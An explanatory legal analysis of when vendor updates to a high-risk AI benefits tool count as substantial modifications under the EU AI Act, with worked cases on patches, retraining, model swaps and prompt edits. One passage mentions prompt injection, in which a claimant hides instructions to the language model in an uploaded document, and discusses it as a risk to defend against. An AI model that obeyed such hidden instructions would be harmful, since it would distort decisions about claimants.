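# When a vendor's model update counts as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act

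## What the Act requires of high-risk systems, and what a vendor update is

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets common rules for selling and using artificial intelligence across the EU. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and leaves most systems with light duties or none. High-risk systems include software that helps an agency decide who gets a benefit or helps a judge apply the law. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, among other changes.

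Before releasing a high-risk system, the company behind it has to show that it meets a list of requirements. Vendors usually keep changing AI products after release, by patching them, retraining them or swapping the model inside them. Under the Act, such a change is a "substantial modification" if, roughly, the original check did not cover it and it affects the system's compliance or alters what the system is for. A substantial modification requires a new check. Whether an ordinary vendor update counts as one therefore depends on exactly what the company checked, and for which use.

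### One check before release, duties afterwards

The AI Act borrows its design from EU product-safety law. Recital 9, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, ties the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for putting products on the market. Under that scheme, lawmakers specify what a product must achieve. Before the first sale, the manufacturer demonstrates that the product meets those requirements and attaches the CE mark. It may then sell the product anywhere in the Union. Market surveillance authorities mostly get involved later, when something looks wrong.

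The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply both before and after release. The check before release is the conformity assessment, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 (European Commission, *Article 3*). After release, the provider (roughly, the maker) must report serious incidents and run a post-market monitoring system, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to spot anything that needs correcting.

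Who does the checking? Usually the provider itself. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems for every Annex III area except biometrics follow a procedure of "internal control", with no outside body involved. So the file against which anyone later measures an update is normally one that the vendor wrote. The vendor also decides how wide to draw it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank on European regulation, calls this a strategic choice: a broad initial assessment covers more future changes and leaves fewer to reassess. (CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all members, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.)

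The scheme works best for products that change little after they leave the factory, such as lifts. A company that runs a tool over the internet can change it for every customer overnight, so a single assessment could soon be out of date. Article 43(4) therefore requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the provider intends to sell the modified system on or the current user keeps using it.

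### The uses that concern courts and public agencies

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, it is itself a product under EU safety legislation, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that legislation demands an outside assessment. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, it serves one of the uses on a list that spans eight areas. Public bodies mostly meet the second route. Four entries matter most to them, in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page:

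- **Benefits (point 5(a)).** Systems with which public authorities evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, healthcare included, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.
- **Law enforcement (point 6).** Systems that assess the risk of someone offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, that evaluate the reliability of evidence, that profile people during an investigation, or that work as polygraphs.
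- **Migration and asylum (point 7).** Systems that help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, that assess the risk a person entering the country poses, or that identify people at the border, along with polygraphs again.
- **Administration of justice (point 8(a)).** Systems that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law to a concrete set of facts.

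The European Commission describes an example of the last, a tool for judges with many near-identical cases. It extracts the facts from each claim, searches for similar earlier decisions and drafts passages for the judgment.

Each of these entries covers systems "intended to be used" in a certain way, so whether a system is covered depends on its intended purpose much more than on its technology. Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider means the system for, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

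Of two similar tools, one may be high-risk and the other not. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a person's claim is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts for the case handler, such as the applicant's age, also falls within point 5(a), but it is not high-risk because Article 6(3) exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. Software that only routes claims to the right office falls outside point 5(a). Software that flags claims for a fraud investigation is high-risk, even though a human takes over afterwards, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's payments.

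These examples are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind a court. They appear on the same information platform as the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. The Commission was still collecting comments on those guidelines in May 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Feedback sought on EC guidelines for high-risk AI systems classification* (2026).

### An agency, a vendor and a model supplier

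For example, an agency that pays unemployment benefit might buy a tool from a vendor to help its case handlers. When a claim comes in, the tool gathers the application data and compares them with other databases. It adds this material to the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends the combined prompt to a general-purpose language model. The vendor did not build the model, and a separate company, the model supplier, runs it on its own machines and charges for access.

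The model returns an assessment with reasons. The tool's filters screen the assessment, the tool converts it into a score, and any claim that scores below a set threshold goes to a closer manual review. The case handler then sees a recommendation on whether the person qualifies, for how long and for how much, and makes the decision. The European Commission lists a very similar tool among its examples for point 5(a), and this one is clearly high-risk even though a human makes the final decision.

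The vendor is the provider, which Article 3 defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. The agency is the deployer, the body that uses the system under its authority. A public body can also be a provider. If this agency had commissioned the tool from a contractor and launched it under its own name, it would have the provider's duties.

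The model supplier is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. Such suppliers have had their own duties since 2 August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. None of these is an assessment of the model's performance on benefit claims.

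That gap follows from the Act's distinction between a model and a system. According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The high-risk requirements apply to the system. In the example, the vendor assesses its tool with the supplier's model inside. When the supplier later changes the model, it changes part of a product that the vendor has already assessed and that an agency relies on.

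Article 25(4), as reworded in the Omnibus, requires the vendor and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act.

### The high-risk requirements

Behind the requirements lies a worry that the European Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates with benefit claims: people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, and so cannot easily tell whether it treated an applicant unfairly. Article 8 obliges high-risk systems to comply with Articles 9 to 15, taking account of their intended purpose. In short:

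- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- **Data (Article 10).** The data sets for training, validation and testing have to meet quality criteria, which include being sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect and an examination for bias.
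- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** Before release the provider draws up a file from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- **Logging (Article 12).** The system automatically records events as it runs, so that people can later trace what happened.
- **Transparency (Article 13).** The deployer gets instructions that allow it to interpret the output and use it properly, including the system's known limits.
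- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The design has to let people monitor the system, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system has to perform at an appropriate level, keep doing so throughout its life, and withstand errors and attacks.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems contain hardly any numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider declares in the instructions what level the system reaches. For the benefits tool, that declared figure may be the most definite benchmark available for judging an update.

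Technical standards were supposed to supply more detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and then published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). By the time of that update, one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

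### When the rules apply

The missing standards are a large part of why the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. In the Omnibus the European Union replaced it with two later ones:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Article 6(2) and Annex III), which covers the benefits tool and nearly everything else that concerns courts and agencies;
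- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their place in a regulated product (Article 6(1) and Annex I).

Both dates are fixed and, according to Legal 500, do not depend on the standards being ready, so a vendor that waits for another postponement risks missing them. A separate rule applies to tools already on the market or in service before these dates.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The duty to reassess a substantially modified system is in Article 43, in Section 5. On a literal reading, that duty has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But no system is subject to it until the rules that make a system high-risk also apply.

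### What a vendor can change

The Act does not list types of update. Its preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, gives two examples of changes that may affect compliance, a new operating system and a new software architecture, but neither helps much with a tool built around a language model. CERRE proposes that the Commission's future guidelines classify changes more finely, by whether they occur in the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards, or the organisation around it. Most updates a vendor could make to the benefits tool fall into six kinds.

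- **Security patch.** The vendor closes a hole in the code, say one that let a claimant open other people's files. The vendor normally means such a patch to leave the recommendations alone.
- **Retraining on fresh data.** The vendor adjusts a trained component, such as the part that produces the score, using newer data of the same kind. CERRE's example is a hiring tool retrained on the latest twelve months of applications, whose performance may shift slightly between demographic groups as a side effect.
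- **Replacement of the underlying model.** The tool starts to call a newer model, from the same supplier or another. Every recommendation now comes from a different source, even if the screens look the same to the case handler.
- **New system prompt.** The vendor rewrites the standing instructions. One added sentence, for instance that missing payslips are a reason for doubt, could turn many recommendations around without any retraining.
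- **Changed filters or thresholds.** The vendor alters what the filters block, or moves the score below which a claim goes to manual review. In a hiring case that CERRE describes, the customer lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page, and the risks may shift although no code or training data has changed.
- **Added tools.** The model gains the ability to act, for example to query a population register or to write to claimants for documents. This may improve the recommendations, and it also lets the system do more before a person looks.

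CERRE's organisational layer covers changes such as a new arrangement for human oversight. These changes can accompany a software update, as when a vendor tells the agency that a new version needs one reviewer per claim instead of two.

The amount of engineering in an update is a poor guide to its effect on claimants, because a large patch may change no decisions and a five-minute edit to the system prompt may change thousands. Some changes also come from the vendor's model supplier. If the tool calls the supplier's model by a general name instead of a fixed version, the supplier can put a new model behind that name and change the tool's behaviour overnight, without the vendor doing anything.

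## The definition of substantial modification, element by element

The Act has one definition of substantial modification for all these updates, in Article 3(23). A vendor can apply it as a series of questions, here with the key words of the article as the European Commission reproduces them:

1. Is there "a change to an AI system"? If not, there is no substantial modification.
2. Did the change come "after its placing on the market or putting into service"? If not, it belongs to the initial assessment.
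3. Is the change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment"? If the assessment did foresee or plan it, there is no substantial modification.
4. As a result of the change, is it true that compliance with the high-risk requirements "is affected"? If so, the change is a substantial modification.
5. If compliance is unaffected, does the change still bring "a modification to the intended purpose for which the AI system has been assessed"? If so, it is a substantial modification. If not, it is an ordinary update.

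To count as a substantial modification, an update must meet all of the first three conditions. It must also affect compliance or change the system's purpose, but it need not do both. A new system prompt for the benefits tool can count because it makes the recommendations less accurate, even though the tool still does the same job. Adapting the tool to asylum applications can count even if it is just as accurate there.

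The article's grammar leaves some doubt about this grouping, because the words "results in a modification" have no clear subject. One could read "not foreseen or planned" as applying only to changes that affect compliance, so that a new purpose would count even if the vendor had planned it. Recital 128 gives this reading some support, because it mentions changes of purpose without an exception for planned ones. CERRE applies the condition to both alternatives, which seems the more natural reading. The choice should rarely matter, because the readings give different results only if the provider planned a second purpose in the assessment file but never assessed the tool for it. If the provider assessed the tool for both purposes, both are part of the assessed purpose, and a later move from one to the other does not modify that purpose.

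### A change to the system, after release

The Act does not define "change" or set a minimum size for one. Article 3(23) also does not specify who has to make the change, so it could be the vendor, the agency or another company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 84*, a deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk.

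The change must be to the AI system. Replacing the language model inside the benefits tool meets this condition even if every other part stays the same. CERRE discusses a vendor that swaps the general-purpose model in a hiring tool for a newer version. It assumes that this is a change but leaves open whether the initial assessment anticipated the swap.

By contrast, a tool that gets worse without anyone changing it has not been modified. For example, a recession might bring the agency many claimants with unusual work histories, on whom the tool makes more mistakes. The tool might then fall below the accuracy that Article 15 requires, and the provider ought to catch this through post-market monitoring.

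The definition is harder to apply to chains of connected systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another, from a different vendor, uses the estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, following a plan it declared in advance. The risk scores shift, and the alarm system may now perform worse. Yet neither system, considered alone, seems to have been substantially modified, because the first vendor had planned its change and the alarm system itself has not changed. CERRE asks where the modification lies in such a chain but does not answer. The same question could arise for an agency whose benefits tool uses scores from another department's software.

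A change can be a substantial modification only if it is made after the system is placed on the market or put into service, so changes during development don't count. "Placing on the market" is the first time anyone supplies the system on the EU market. "Putting into service" is supply for first use directly to the deployer, or for the provider's own use. So if a court builds a tool for its own judges and never sells it, changes made after they start using it for its intended purpose also meet the timing condition.

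Live testing is harder to classify. Suppose the benefits vendor sends one claim in twenty to a new model to compare the results. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which for high-risk systems needs safeguards such as a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE thinks that such a comparison inside an existing service could be either development of a new version or deployment of a modified system. Deployment seems the better description where the new model's output reaches a case handler and can influence a real decision. The vendor would then have to answer the questions above before it sends the first live claim to the new model, rather than when it moves everyone to that model.

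### What the initial assessment foresaw

The vendor has the most control over the condition that the change was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, because it usually carries out that assessment itself.

Article 3(23) sets no standard for how much detail a vendor must write down about a planned change, but it does specify that the change must be foreseen in the assessment that demonstrates compliance. A sales presentation that promises "regular model upgrades" is not part of that assessment. Even in the technical file, the same phrase looks weak, because it does not demonstrate anything about the upgraded tool. For systems that go on learning after release, Article 43(4) explicitly requires the provider to have determined the changes in advance, as part of the initial assessment.

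The definition also refers to "a change", in the singular, so it may not cover small changes that accumulate. A vendor might retrain the scoring component every month, and each time the approval rate for older claimants might fall by half a percentage point. After a year, the rate would be six points lower than in the version the vendor assessed. Because the initial assessment is the reference point, it would make sense to compare the current tool with the assessed version instead of last month's, but the text does not clearly require this. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check, as a backstop, on whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, and concedes that this would create more work for providers.

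If a vendor carries out a new assessment, it presumably becomes the "initial" one against which later updates are judged, because Recital 128 treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system.

### The product-law test behind the definition

According to Recital 128, the rule follows the "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in EU product law. CERRE traces that notion to the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a non-binding manual on EU product rules. Under the guide, an overhauled product is a new product if:

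- the overhaul modifies its original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
- someone makes the product available on the market, or puts it into service where the relevant legislation covers that too.

The law firm White & Case explains in *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce* that all of these conditions must hold and that how they apply depends on the individual case. The Blue Guide repeats the test for software, with "software update" in place of "overhaul". It also has a more lenient rule for everyday fixes, under which software updates and repairs can count as maintenance as long as they do not modify the product in such a way that its compliance "may be affected".

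The AI Act differs from this approach in several ways, most of which make its rule stricter. For example, a new purpose matters under the Blue Guide only if the hazard or the risk changes with it, whereas an unforeseen new purpose is enough under Article 3(23), even if it is less dangerous than the old one.

The Act also replaces the condition about hazard and risk with one about compliance. The high-risk requirements include record-keeping, so an update can affect compliance without making any decision worse. A new version of the benefits tool that stopped logging its operations would affect compliance with Article 12 even if every recommendation stayed the same.

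The Act drops the condition about making the product available again, so it covers later changes to a tool whether or not anyone sells it again. In the product law that the Blue Guide describes, the rules largely stop applying once a product reaches its end-user, and they don't cover what the end-user then does with it. That limit would make little sense for a tool that an agency buys once and the vendor updates for years.

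The Blue Guide and Recital 128 also attach different consequences to similar wording about compliance. Under the Blue Guide, an update that may affect compliance no longer qualifies as maintenance, but it must still meet the full test to count as a substantial modification. Under Recital 128, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough to trigger a new assessment. An update that might affect compliance but leaves the hazard and the risk unchanged would therefore require a new assessment under the recital, while under the Blue Guide it would be neither maintenance nor a substantial modification. The recital's description of its approach as following the established notion is thus only roughly right.

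The Blue Guide's passage on spare parts offers only a weak argument to a vendor that replaces a model its supplier has retired. Under that passage, a repairer can replace a worn part with a similar one, for instance because the original is no longer made. Even if technical progress makes the new part perform better, the product does not become new as long as it stays within the use, range of performance and maintenance that its designers had in mind. The analogy is weak because a spare part restores a product to roughly its original behaviour, whereas a new language model may reason differently about every claim. The Blue Guide also has a separate test for software, and the AI Act's own definition takes precedence over the Blue Guide.

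Other EU laws have a similar concept. According to CERRE, the Machinery Regulation will apply a similar definition to machines from January 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, has a definition with the same structure as Article 3(23). For AI systems that are medical devices, Recital 84 preserves an existing rule that certain changes do not count as modifications that could affect compliance.

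### Does "affected" include improvements?

The security patch that stops claimants from opening other people's files improves the tool's cybersecurity, which Article 15 requires of high-risk systems. If the initial assessment did not foresee the patch, does this improvement "affect" compliance and make the patch a substantial modification?

In ordinary English, "affected" can mean changed for better or for worse, and the legislators could have written "adversely affected" but did not. The alternative condition, a change of purpose, is also neutral about direction. In practice, an improvement makes the vendor's evidence out of date just as a deterioration does, because that evidence describes the old version. CERRE calls the definition "direction-neutral" in making a different point, that a modification might take a system out of the high-risk category. Elsewhere, however, CERRE gives examples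 of changes after which a system meets requirements "to a different degree", which does fit improvements.

If improvements counted as substantial modifications, every successful patch that the vendor had not foreseen would require a new conformity assessment, and a vendor might leave a known flaw unfixed while it completed the assessment. CERRE itself warns against an interpretation so broad that providers stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations.

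One could instead treat compliance as all-or-nothing and count only its loss. The benefits tool met Article 15 both before and after the patch, so its compliance would not have changed. The Blue Guide's reference to increased risk gives this reading some support, as does the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the text on Prighter's *Recital 39* page, an update whose sole purpose is to lower cybersecurity risk is generally not a substantial modification, and neither is a small addition such as a new interface language. A feature update that changes a product's original functions can be one.

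But if only an actual loss of compliance counts, the rule has almost no effect. A high-risk system that fails a requirement is unlawful whether or not the change that caused the failure is called a substantial modification, and a new assessment could only confirm the failure. A vendor that believed its new version complied would see no need to reassess it, even though a conformity assessment is supposed to find out whether it does.

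The most workable interpretation is that a change affects compliance when it gives a real reason to doubt that the system still meets a requirement. The initial assessment then no longer demonstrates compliance. Similarly, the version of the Cyber Resilience Act that Springlex (2024) reproduces treats an unforeseen modification as substantial if it "may imply" that the product no longer meets the essential cybersecurity requirements.

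Under this interpretation, a narrow patch would not normally count as a substantial modification, because fixing one flaw gives no reason to think the tool has become less accurate or harder to oversee. A patch that rewrote half the tool might count, even if its purpose was good. An unforeseen replacement of the language model would usually count, even if the vendor expected better results, because a model that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make more of them for a particular group of claimants.

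This interpretation gives the rule a sensible purpose and is consistent with the related laws. But it requires judgement about what counts as a real reason for doubt, and people will disagree about that. No court appears to have decided the point, which is unsurprising because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

### "Is affected" and "may affect"

Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". The European Commission's text of Recital 128 requires only that a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples. The difference matters most when nobody has checked whether an update affects compliance.

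Suppose the vendor moves the benefits tool to a new operating system and runs no tests. If the article requires an actual effect, a market surveillance authority that wanted a new assessment would have to show one, so the vendor would benefit from not testing. If a possible effect is enough, the lack of evidence counts against the vendor. The drafters' example of a new operating system suggests that they had possible effects in mind, because such a change may not alter any of the tool's recommendations.

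A vendor could reply that the article is binding and the recital is not. Under settled EU case law, courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to contradict it. This recital is also a loose summary of the rule in other respects. It refers to compliance with the whole Regulation, while the article refers only to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Its general rule also omits the exception for foreseen changes, which appears only in a later sentence of the recital about systems that continue to learn. On both points the article is clear and should prevail.

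"Affected" is less clear, so a court could reasonably use the recital to interpret it. But almost any change to a complex program could conceivably affect its accuracy or security. If the recital's "may affect" were taken literally, almost every update the vendor had not foreseen would need a new assessment, and the condition would exclude almost nothing.

The two wordings are easier to reconcile if one considers when the vendor has to decide. Before release, the vendor can know only what a change may do, but it can then run tests. If the tool gives the same recommendations on a large sample of past claims under the new operating system, keeps the same logs and passes the same security tests, there is little reason for doubt, and the vendor can fairly conclude that compliance is not affected. If it skips the tests, the doubt remains and a new assessment is still needed. On this view, the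 vendor has to investigate the effects of a new operating system, but the change is not automatically a substantial modification.

The two wordings may therefore differ less in practice than they appear to, at least for a careful vendor. Under the Blue Guide, even a product that counts as new does not need fresh tests or documents for aspects the modification did not affect. Whoever makes the change must demonstrate which parts of the file can stay as they are. A vendor has to find out what its update affected to decide whether to reassess, and if it does reassess, it can reuse much of that work.

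### The guidelines that the Commission still owes

Article 96(1)(c) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the provisions on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 96* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, gives no deadline for them. The Omnibus set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on overlaps with product legislation. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others, when it writes its guidelines, so it ought to consider small agencies that buy their tools from vendors.

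The Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk AI asked about substantial modification, as the industry association AIOTI's *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025) records. The Commission's later list of planned guidelines, which the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces, includes a set on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE reported that work on these guidelines was still under way.

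As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification, even in draft. Two official lists from the summer are consistent with this. The Portuguese government's *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* page lists the guidelines as still expected, with no date for publication or consultation. That is weak evidence alone, because the page also omits the date of the guidelines on prohibited practices, which came out in February 2025. *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a list by Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), links to four sets of Commission guidelines, none on substantial modification.

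CERRE would like the guidelines to list changes that normally do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. It also notes that the EU is revising the product-safety framework that the concept comes from, so the Blue Guide's version may change. Until the guidelines appear, each vendor has to interpret "affected" for itself, and two vendors could make the same update to similar tools and disagree about whether to reassess them.

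## When an update affects compliance

If an update leaves the tool's purpose unchanged but the vendor's initial assessment did not foresee it, the vendor has to reassess the tool when there is a real reason to doubt that the updated tool still meets the high-risk requirements. This test is hard to apply without more detail. CERRE has proposed criteria for the AI Act, the Commission has explained a nearly identical definition of substantial modification in the Cyber Resilience Act, and medical regulators have a flowchart for software changes. These don't bind vendors under the AI Act, but they help with most common updates.

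### CERRE's criteria and layers

CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidelines treat an effect on compliance as likely in any of these situations:

- The system gains a function that brings new or greater risks. The benefits tool might start writing to claimants by itself, for example.
- Its behaviour changes so that it performs its task significantly differently, for example by recommending refusal for many more people who qualify.
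- Its behaviour changes so that other qualities, such as bias, robustness or interpretability, differ significantly. The tool might be right as often as before but make most of its mistakes on claims from the self-employed.

The word "significantly" does not appear in Article 3(23), so CERRE proposes a somewhat higher threshold than the article does. Someone must also decide what counts as significant. CERRE would support the criteria with numerical thresholds where feasible, provided they do not favour one technology over another. For the benefits tool, the accuracy the vendor declares in its instructions is an obvious candidate, but a single figure for all claimants would not reveal the problem affecting self-employed claimants.

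The criteria could also miss an update that switched off the logging required by Article 12, because they cover only functions, behaviour and output. Checking the update against each of Articles 9 to 15 takes longer but leaves fewer gaps.

CERRE fills out its four layers of change as follows:

- **The model.** Examples are fine-tuning on different data, further training on human feedback, distillation into a smaller model, and "unlearning", which removes something the model has learned.
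- **The rest of the system.** The vendor adds external tools or data sources, or revises the system prompt in a way that unlocks new capabilities.
- **The safeguards.** The vendor reconfigures input or output filters, or moves a safety threshold.
- **The organisation.** Human oversight changes, or responsibility for monitoring moves from one party to another.

The typology helps a vendor notice changes that it might not think of as updates, but it doesn't determine whether a change counts as a substantial modification. For instance, the added sentence about missing payslips unlocks no new capability but may still affect compliance.

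CERRE wants its proposed lists of examples to be usable by engineers as well as lawyers, but it leaves the Commission to fill them in.

### The Cyber Resilience Act guidance

Article 3(30) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification using the same two alternatives as the AI Act, but its compliance test covers only cybersecurity requirements. The Commission published final guidance on that law on 27 July 2026. It is non-binding and includes 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. CERRE's paper, published a month earlier, drew on the draft guidance.

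For software, the manufacturer has to consider how the update changes the product's risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists the main factors: whether the update opens new routes for attack, enables new kinds of attack, materially alters the risk profile, or changes the harm an already identified attack could do.

The size of a change does not determine whether it is a substantial modification. Star (2026), a technology company, describes two of the Commission's examples. In one, a manufacturer adds a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the user's device. The feature is minor, but it is a substantial modification because a thief could steal the tokens, a risk the original assessment did not cover. In the other, a manufacturer corrects a flaw in how the software checks what users enter. The correction may be technically significant, but it is not a substantial modification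 because it adds no new risk or purpose.

A vendor could ask similar questions about wrong and unfair decisions. Does the update give the benefits tool a new way to fail? Does it make a known mistake more likely or more harmful? If so, did the initial assessment already deal with that risk? CERRE likewise thinks the guidance is useful to the AI Act mainly for its method, because the guidance's thresholds concern only cybersecurity.

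The method works less well for a language model than for a login page. An engineer can see from a login page's design that stored tokens could be stolen, but nobody can tell from a retrained model's design which claimants it will treat worse. For many AI updates, the vendor can answer these questions only by running tests.

The guidance also supports the view that a pure improvement does not "affect" compliance. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act use nearly the same words, and the Commission reads them in the Cyber Resilience Act as referring to new or increased risks. It would need a reason to read them differently in the AI Act. A court could still distinguish the two laws, because only the Cyber Resilience Act has a recital that deals expressly with security updates.

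The benefits tool may well fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, that law does not cover remotely run software that people only open in a browser, unless the software supports the functions of a product that the law does cover. If the tool does fall outside the law, the guidance applies only by analogy.

### The flowchart for medical devices

CERRE also recommends learning from how medical devices are regulated. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), usually called MDCG 2020-3, applies to devices still sold under certificates from before the current Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer may keep selling such a device unless it significantly changes the design or purpose. After a significant change, the device needs full certification under the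 current regulation before it can ship again, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3*. The group is made up of member-state representatives, and its guidance does not state the Commission's official position.

The manufacturer works through a main chart of six questions that lead to more detailed charts. SQS's *MDCG 2020-3* lists Chart C as the one for software. According to a Chinese-language summary of the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, security patches that add no functions are normally not significant, while new clinical functions and major algorithm changes that affect clinical output normally are.

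Sorting changes by type gives quick, predictable answers, which vendors of AI tools would welcome. But the flowchart is for deciding whether a device may keep its old certificate, which is a different question from whether an update affects compliance. For a language model, the result also depends heavily on what counts as "major", because almost any retraining changes some of the output.

For the benefits tool, a vendor can combine these approaches by identifying the high-risk requirements that an update could affect, considering whether the update creates new or greater risks for claimants, and testing the new version where the answer is unclear. The verdicts below follow this method and assume that the initial assessment did not foresee the update. They are inferences, and the Commission's forthcoming guidelines may differ from them.

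### Security patch

The patch that stops claimants from opening each other's files relates to Article 15, which covers cybersecurity. It corrects an access check and does not change the model, the prompt or the thresholds. Like the Commission's example of a corrected input check, it is not a substantial modification, regardless of how much code the vendor rewrote.

A different fix for the leak could count as a substantial modification. In its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission amended a paragraph to explain when a security update counts. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an update counts, for example, if it creates unforeseen risks by materially altering data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. If the vendor fixed the leak by moving all claim files to another company's storage service, the vendor would have to assess the risks of that connection.

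Security fixes to the AI component need more care because they can make the tool less accurate. For example, a claimant might hide instructions to the language model in an uploaded document (prompt injection). A new filter against this attack could also reject legitimate documents, such as letters in another language. Article 15 covers both cybersecurity and accuracy, so the vendor should test the filter on past claims before concluding that the patch is harmless.

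A vendor also can't avoid this analysis by bundling a larger change with a security update. Under the Cyber Resilience Act recital that Springlex reproduces, it doesn't matter whether a feature update comes separately or together with a security update. The same should hold under the AI Act, so a "security release" that also replaces the language model needs the same analysis as any other model replacement.

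### Retraining on the same kind of data

Retraining brings in a new data set, so it always bears on compliance with Article 10. It may also change the system's accuracy, which Article 15 covers. CERRE recommends that routine changes during a system's life generally not count as substantial modifications, but it does not decide whether retraining the hiring tool in its example counts as one.

That seems right for the benefits tool if the vendor uses the same sources and method, checks the new data as carefully as the old, and finds that the tool still performs as declared. The vendor has to check performance for groups of claimants as well as the average. Suppose accuracy rises from 91% to 92% overall but falls from 88% to 82% for self-employed claimants. The retraining should then count as a substantial modification, because the higher average doesn't remove the doubt about the tool's performance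 for self-employed claimants.

Data of the same kind can also differ in ways that the vendor does not notice. If the agency ran a campaign against fraud last year, its case handlers may have refused more borderline claims, and a tool trained on the new data would learn to do the same. If case handlers mostly followed the tool's recommendations, the tool would learn partly from its own earlier output. In both cases the data come from the same database in the same format, but the vendor's original evidence about data quality no longer applies to them.

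### Replacement of the model

A new language model can affect compliance with almost every requirement for high-risk systems. Its accuracy and resistance to manipulation (Article 15) may differ from the old model's. The vendor's risk analysis (Article 9) and the limits described in its instructions (Article 13) were written for the old model. Human oversight (Article 14) may suffer because case handlers learned when to distrust the model's reasons by working with the old one.

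In CERRE's hiring example, the newer model significantly affects the tool's predictive accuracy, and CERRE leaves open only whether the vendor had provided for the switch in advance. CERRE therefore seems to assume that the switch affects compliance. The medical flowchart would probably lead to the same result, because a new model is a major change to the algorithm and affects its output.

The vendor could in principle use tests to remove doubt about compliance, as it can for a new operating system, but it would have to test much more. Vendors choose a new model because it behaves differently, so checking that the recommendations stay the same would not help. The vendor would have to show that the new model is accurate enough, treats groups of claimants fairly, gives usable reasons and resists manipulation, which is most of the work of a new conformity assessment. An unforeseen replacement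 should therefore count as a substantial modification in nearly every case.

### Rewritten system prompt

A new system prompt involves no training data, so Article 10 matters less than Articles 9 and 15. Whether the update affects compliance depends on what the new prompt instructs the model to do.

If the vendor only asks for shorter paragraphs or a different date format, a quick check that the recommendations stay the same should be enough. But the sentence about missing payslips creates a new reason to doubt a claim, and it affects some people much more than others, such as carers, casual workers and people whose former employer has gone bankrupt. Like the "remember me" option, it is a tiny change with a risk that nobody assessed. It should count as a substantial modification unless tests show that it barely changes the treatment of these groups.

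Suppose parliament raises the income limit for the benefit and the vendor puts the new figure in the prompt. Thousands of recommendations may change overnight, and they should, because the old ones would now be wrong. The tool still applies the current rules to each claim, so if the vendor confirms that it applies the new limit correctly, this is an ordinary update. A large number of changed recommendations is therefore a good reason to investigate an update, but it isn't enough to establish that the update is a substantial modification.

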